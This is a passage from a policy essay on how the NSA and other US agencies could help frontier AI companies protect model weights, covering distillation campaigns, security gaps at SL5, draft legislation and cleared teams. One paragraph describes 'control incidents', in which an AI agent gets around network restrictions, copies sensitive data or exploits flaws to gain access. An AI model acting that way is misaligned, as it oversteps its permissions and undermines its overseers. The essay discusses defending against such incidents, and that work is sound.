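The most detailed warning so far concerns distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology*, the White House promised in April 2026 to alert AI companies to foreign distillation campaigns and help them develop defenses. Writers at Lawfare welcomed the quick response but found the specific commitments underwhelming.

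In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) provided the promised information in a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies said that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, and that the Chinese government probably knew.

The advisory describes how the campaigns avoid detection. The distillers buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. They send requests through cloud providers, resellers that hide who the customer is, and a gray market of proxies known as "transfer stations". If a provider blocks one path, their software automatically switches to another. They also check answer quality for signs that a company has started defending itself.

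The government is well placed to explain this, because a distiller that spreads its requests over four providers may look like an ordinary busy customer to each of them. The advisory carries no restrictions on sharing, so every engineer at an AI company can read it, but so can the Chinese companies, which can then change their methods. Since distillation doesn't require a break-in, the advisory doesn't help much with protecting weights.

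In October the NSA, NIST and CISA published ten practices for handling "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that its user didn't intend. For example, an agent might get around its network restrictions, copy sensitive data to another system, or exploit a flaw to gain access it shouldn't have. The practices cover preparation, detection, response and recovery. Some of the preparation would also help against a human thief, who might leave traces in the same records as an agent. But the guidance addresses mistakes and misbehavior by AI systems during testing, not foreign spies.

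The center has partnered with selected AI companies since 2024, but there is no public account of what those companies received. There is also no clear public record of the NSA giving a frontier AI company a classified briefing on a threat to its own models. The closest example is a summer 2026 briefing on the June order's testing framework, which covered how the government would assess the companies' models, not who was trying to steal them. Only a handful of companies attended, a source told Fortune in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

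Former officials think the government is doing too little. H.R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, told the House Intelligence Committee in July that counterintelligence, the effort to stop foreign spies, had "lagged way behind". Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, said Chinese intelligence would now be looking at frontier AI companies as well as government secrets. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) notes that the White House had ordered the FBI and intelligence agencies to protect quantum research from spies, but hadn't set up an equivalent counterintelligence framework for AI.

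### What the NSA wants from companies

"We want access to all the models," Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026. DiMolfetta explains that this could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or using a model to test the security of classified networks. Kosiba wouldn't say which companies were involved or whether any had shown the NSA an unreleased model.

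The agency already uses some of these models for its own work. According to New York Times reporting cited by DiMolfetta, it has tried versions of Anthropic's Mythos on the defenses of US military networks. It has also tested how well Mythos can find weaknesses in networks belonging to China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that the NSA had an early version of Mythos in April, when CISA, the civilian agency that helps hospitals and utilities defend themselves, did not.

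The government's documents are more specific about what companies give the government than about what they receive from it. The June order states how long the government may have a model before other partners receive it. No public document commits the NSA to warn a company when it learns of a plan to steal the company's model weights, or sets a deadline for the warning.

Sharing a model has some advantages for the company. An agency that relies on a model has a reason to care whether a rival steals it, and engineers who install it on a classified network may learn something from the staff who protect that network. But if the government holds its own copy of the weights, there is one more place to steal them from. The June order requires protections covering confidentiality, computer security and insider risk when the government receives a model before release. A company would be wise to agree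 on the details, including who may copy the weights and when the government must delete them.

### The dispute with Anthropic

In 2026 the Defense Department argued with Anthropic over the company's limits on some military uses of its models. When Anthropic declined to relax some of them, the department designated it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's lawsuit was still going on in August, and a federal judge had temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, according to DiMolfetta.

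The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it got exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models. Parts of the agency temporarily lost access to Mythos 5 because of a separate export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration, which has since lifted the restrictions.

Much less is known about whether Anthropic lost any help from the NSA. No public report describes the agency providing the company with threat intelligence or security services before the dispute, or withdrawing them. Anthropic was still in contact with the government later in the year, when it reported its discoveries about encryption.

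Under the rules, a company could lose help because of such a dispute. A company that lost both its military contracts and its access to the Defense Department's non-public information would no longer qualify for the NSA's free contractor services. NSPM-11 directs agencies to end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. One of those policies is that no company should be able to disable an AI system the military depends on, or change it without the government's knowledge and approval.

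Agencies may grant exceptions lasting up to a year, and the memorandum mentions threat intelligence sharing as a possible reason for one. The government could therefore keep exchanging warnings with a company while refusing to buy its products. But the company would depend on an agency head's decision, which the agency would have to reconsider every year.

### Matching needs to supply

A frontier AI company needs several kinds of protection that the NSA knows a lot about. Some of this knowledge is public, and the NSA restricts the rest to people with clearances, government contracts or both.

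| Need | Public | Restricted | Possible route | What the company would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hardened operating systems | SELinux code and policies | Which flaws foreign services use to get around such defenses | Open-source code | Engineers to write and maintain rules for its own servers |
| Layered encryption | Capability packages, approved algorithms and components list | Assessments of the risks that remain | Commercial Solutions for Classified | Products from two vendors, and a government project to see the assessments |
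| Gateways between networks of different secrecy | General design principles | Most detailed requirements and test results | Government contract or joint research | A sponsor, and a gateway adapted to AI traffic |
| Shielding against electronic emissions | Specification for shielded enclosures | Some emission limits, and what foreign services can pick up | Published specifications and specialist contractors | Shielded rooms and qualified testers |
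| Hardware supply-chain checks | Firmware guidelines and acceptance tests | Which suppliers or shipments a foreign service has compromised | Cybersecurity Collaboration Center or an industry working group | An inspection laboratory and someone cleared to receive tips |
| Insider vetting | The criteria for granting clearances | Government records and intelligence about recruitment attempts | NSPM-11 partnership, probably with the FBI | Legal authority, staff consent and a fair way to appeal |
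| Warnings of specific operations | Joint advisories | Foreign services' plans, targets and unpublished indicators | Cybersecurity Collaboration Center | Analysts, and cleared staff with authority to act |
| Expert attack testing | Known techniques and commercial testing tools | NSA operators' methods and secret flaws | NSPM-11 joint exercises, or hiring former staff | Strict limits on what testers may see and keep |

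Some restricted material is unclassified. NSA's *Cybersecurity Advisories & Guidance* lists documents that readers can open only with a Defense Department access card, including one on protecting satellite communications. An AI company's engineers may therefore be unable to read a document that a contractor with a card can download.

### Where Security Level 5 depends on restricted knowledge

A company can build hardened operating systems and layered encryption mostly from public material. Security Level 5 (SL5), RAND's level for stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states, also requires defenses that are hard to evaluate from outside the government.

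Gateways are one example. A gateway between a secret network and a less secret one inspects all traffic between them and lets through only what fits its rules. An AI company might put one between the computers that hold its weights and the rest of its network. If the weights fill 2 terabytes and the gateway lets out only 10 kilobytes a second, a thief would need more than six years to send them through it.

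That would work for a research cluster that sends out short reports. But a service that gives customers a billion 2-kilobyte answers a day legitimately sends out 2 terabytes daily, so its gateway can't rely on a speed limit and would have to detect stolen weights disguised as answers. The NSA has decades of experience moving data safely between networks, but mostly data like military email, so even its restricted requirements would need some adapting.

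Computers also give off faint electronic signals, which someone nearby with the right equipment can sometimes use to reconstruct data, such as an encryption key. A company can use public specifications to build and test a shielded room that weakens these signals by 100 decibels, which reduces their power by a factor of 10 billion. But it can't look up how faint a signal a foreign intelligence service can still use, so it may build far more shielding than it needs or slightly too little.

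Intelligence could make the biggest difference for hardware. Suppose a foreign service has tampered with 5 of the 50,000 servers in a data center. If the company takes apart 500 servers at random, it has only about a 5 percent chance of picking at least one of the five. If the NSA can tell the company which shipment of 500 contains them, the company can inspect all 500. An inspector still has to recognize the tampering, and a change inside a chip may be almost impossible to see.

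A private employer can check its staff's references and, with permission, their criminal and financial records, but it can't find out that a foreign intelligence officer has written a message about recruiting one of its engineers. Some insiders also work for themselves. Leon Ding, an engineer at Google, took over 2,000 pages of the company's AI secrets while he was setting up his own business in China. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026. In a case like that, carefully monitoring what staff copy may be more useful than government vetting.

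Warnings about specific operations matter at SL5 because a top-priority operation can last for years and use methods nobody has seen before. A company can't watch all its suppliers equally closely. If it learns that hackers are studying the firm that maintains its cooling system, it can cut off that firm's remote access the same day.

Expert testing would show how well the company's defenses hold up against people who have broken into foreign networks professionally. But the NSA probably wouldn't use its best undisclosed vulnerabilities in such a test, because the company's monitoring might record them. Passing would show only that the company could resist skilled people using methods the agency was willing to reveal, which is less than SL5 requires.

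A company without the restricted knowledge can compensate with large safety margins, such as thicker shielding, fewer people with access to the weights, and equipment from several suppliers. Some of the spending on these measures will be wasted, and the company still won't know whether it has missed the method its attacker plans to use.

### A security playbook from Congress

Two bills would give the NSA a more detailed job than section 6601 does. The House version, the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (2025), would have the NSA's AI center write an "AI Security Playbook" on defending advanced AI from theft. NSA staff would interview experts, study companies' safety plans and visit their AI development sites. They would also work with a federally funded research center that has already studied how to protect models from nation-states.

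The playbook would have to identify any level of security that companies could reach only with substantial government involvement. It would also describe a hypothetical project to build advanced AI in a highly secure government environment, including how to handle staff security clearances and protect the model weights. Under the bill, this part wouldn't authorize or require any regulation.

The Senate's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) omits the hypothetical project. It would require advice on protecting model weights, vetting staff, controlling network access and countering spies. It would also require the NSA to prepare classified material for briefing service providers. Congress had not passed the bill by February 2026, though section 6601 already contained some similar requirements.

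The bills' main advantage over section 6601 is that they set deadlines. The House bill would require a progress report to Congress within 90 days and a final report within 270, while the Senate bill would allow 180 and 365 days. Both would require a public version of the final report. Congress could add a deadline and a requirement for a public version to the existing law more easily than it could start again.

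Even a very good playbook wouldn't warn a company that someone was attacking it. AI data centers also change quickly, so parts of the playbook could be out of date within a year of publication. Another objection is that the House bill's hypothetical project could become a plan for the government to take over AI development. The bill doesn't give anyone that power, but officials in a crisis often use a plan that already exists. But if SL5 does require a government facility, Congress and the companies would benefit from knowing that before a crisis.

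### Cleared teams inside companies

A company could get clearances for a small security team and an approved room where the team could read intelligence. In *A New Counterintelligence Map for the AI Age*, David Feith of the Hudson Institute recommended a broader, lasting agreement to the House Intelligence Committee. The government would give frontier AI companies classified threat intelligence, help with investigations and vetting, and quick coordination during incidents. In return, the companies would meet serious standards for controlling access, monitoring their systems and responding to break-ins.

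A cleared team would be most useful if other staff carried out its orders without asking why. The company could agree in advance that the team may order them to block an internet address, search old records, reset an employee's password or disconnect a machine. These actions reveal much less than repairing a software flaw does. The NSA would still need to approve them in some cases, since even blocking an address could alert the hackers.

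Clearance rules would make such a team slow to set up and would exclude most foreign nationals. The team would also be an obvious target for spies, because its members would know both the company's defenses and some government secrets.

Oversight is a harder problem. If the team disconnects an important training cluster, an uncleared chief executive can't check whether the reason was good, and may wonder whether the team is protecting the company or doing the NSA a favor. At least one senior executive and one board member should therefore have the same clearances as the team. The company could also keep a record of every unexplained order and have the cleared executive review it each month.

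### Treating AI companies like defense contractors

The government could treat frontier AI companies as defense contractors for security purposes. They would then qualify for the NSA's free services and unpublished reports, and a contract might also give them the government sponsor they need for a facility clearance. NSPM-11 allows similar technical support.

The reports and the chance to ask NSA analysts questions would probably be the most useful part for a large AI company. But if the company's access depended on a contract, the Defense Department could threaten to cut off that access during a disagreement about something else, such as how the military may use a model. The dispute with Anthropic shows that such disagreements happen, though there is no evidence that the department used security help as leverage in that case.

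Feith argued for a graduated system rather than turning every promising startup into a classified contractor. A company whose technology had become strategically important would get better threat intelligence, a named official to call, voluntary security assessments and advice on foreign investors. Stricter duties would apply only if it later received classified information or sensitive contracts. Feith also said the government often notices an important company only after it wins a defense contract or suffers a break-in, a problem this system would help with.

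Officials would have to decide which companies qualified. If they relied on the June order's "covered frontier model" label, smaller companies couldn't easily tell how close they were to qualifying, because the test is classified. Smaller and open-source developers already worry that the government's private talks with a few large companies will shape the market, according to Fortune. Free protection for those large companies could add to their advantage. The government could reduce this problem by publishing its criteria for security help and keeping them separate from the classified test.

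### More help against spies, and more sharing between companies

A counterintelligence program for AI, like the one for quantum research, would put particular officials in charge of finding out who is trying to recruit AI companies' staff. The FBI would probably have to do much of the work inside the United States, using intelligence from the NSA and others.

Such a program could easily harm innocent people. Suppose a company has 2,000 employees, one of whom works for a foreign intelligence service. A check that wrongly flags 1 percent of honest staff would put about 20 innocent people under suspicion. Many of them might be flagged only because they have relatives abroad, and some would probably leave for companies in other countries. Feith also wanted security measures to protect civil liberties and openness. A company could do that by using a flag only as a reason to look more closely,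 and by letting people respond before they lose access to their work.

AI companies can share information about some threats without waiting for the government. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has set up a system for exchanging information about threats to frontier AI and allocated more than $10 million to security research and evaluations, according to its publication *The AI Security Landscape*. If one company finds a new distillation method in its records, the others can look for it the same week without needing security clearances.

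The forum could also pass on what the government learns. The NSA could write one unclassified warning and send it to every member at once, so no company would get it first because of a military contract. Companies outside the forum would need another way to receive it. A warning written for a whole industry would leave out details about any one company's network, so the NSA would still need a direct contact at the company the hackers targeted.
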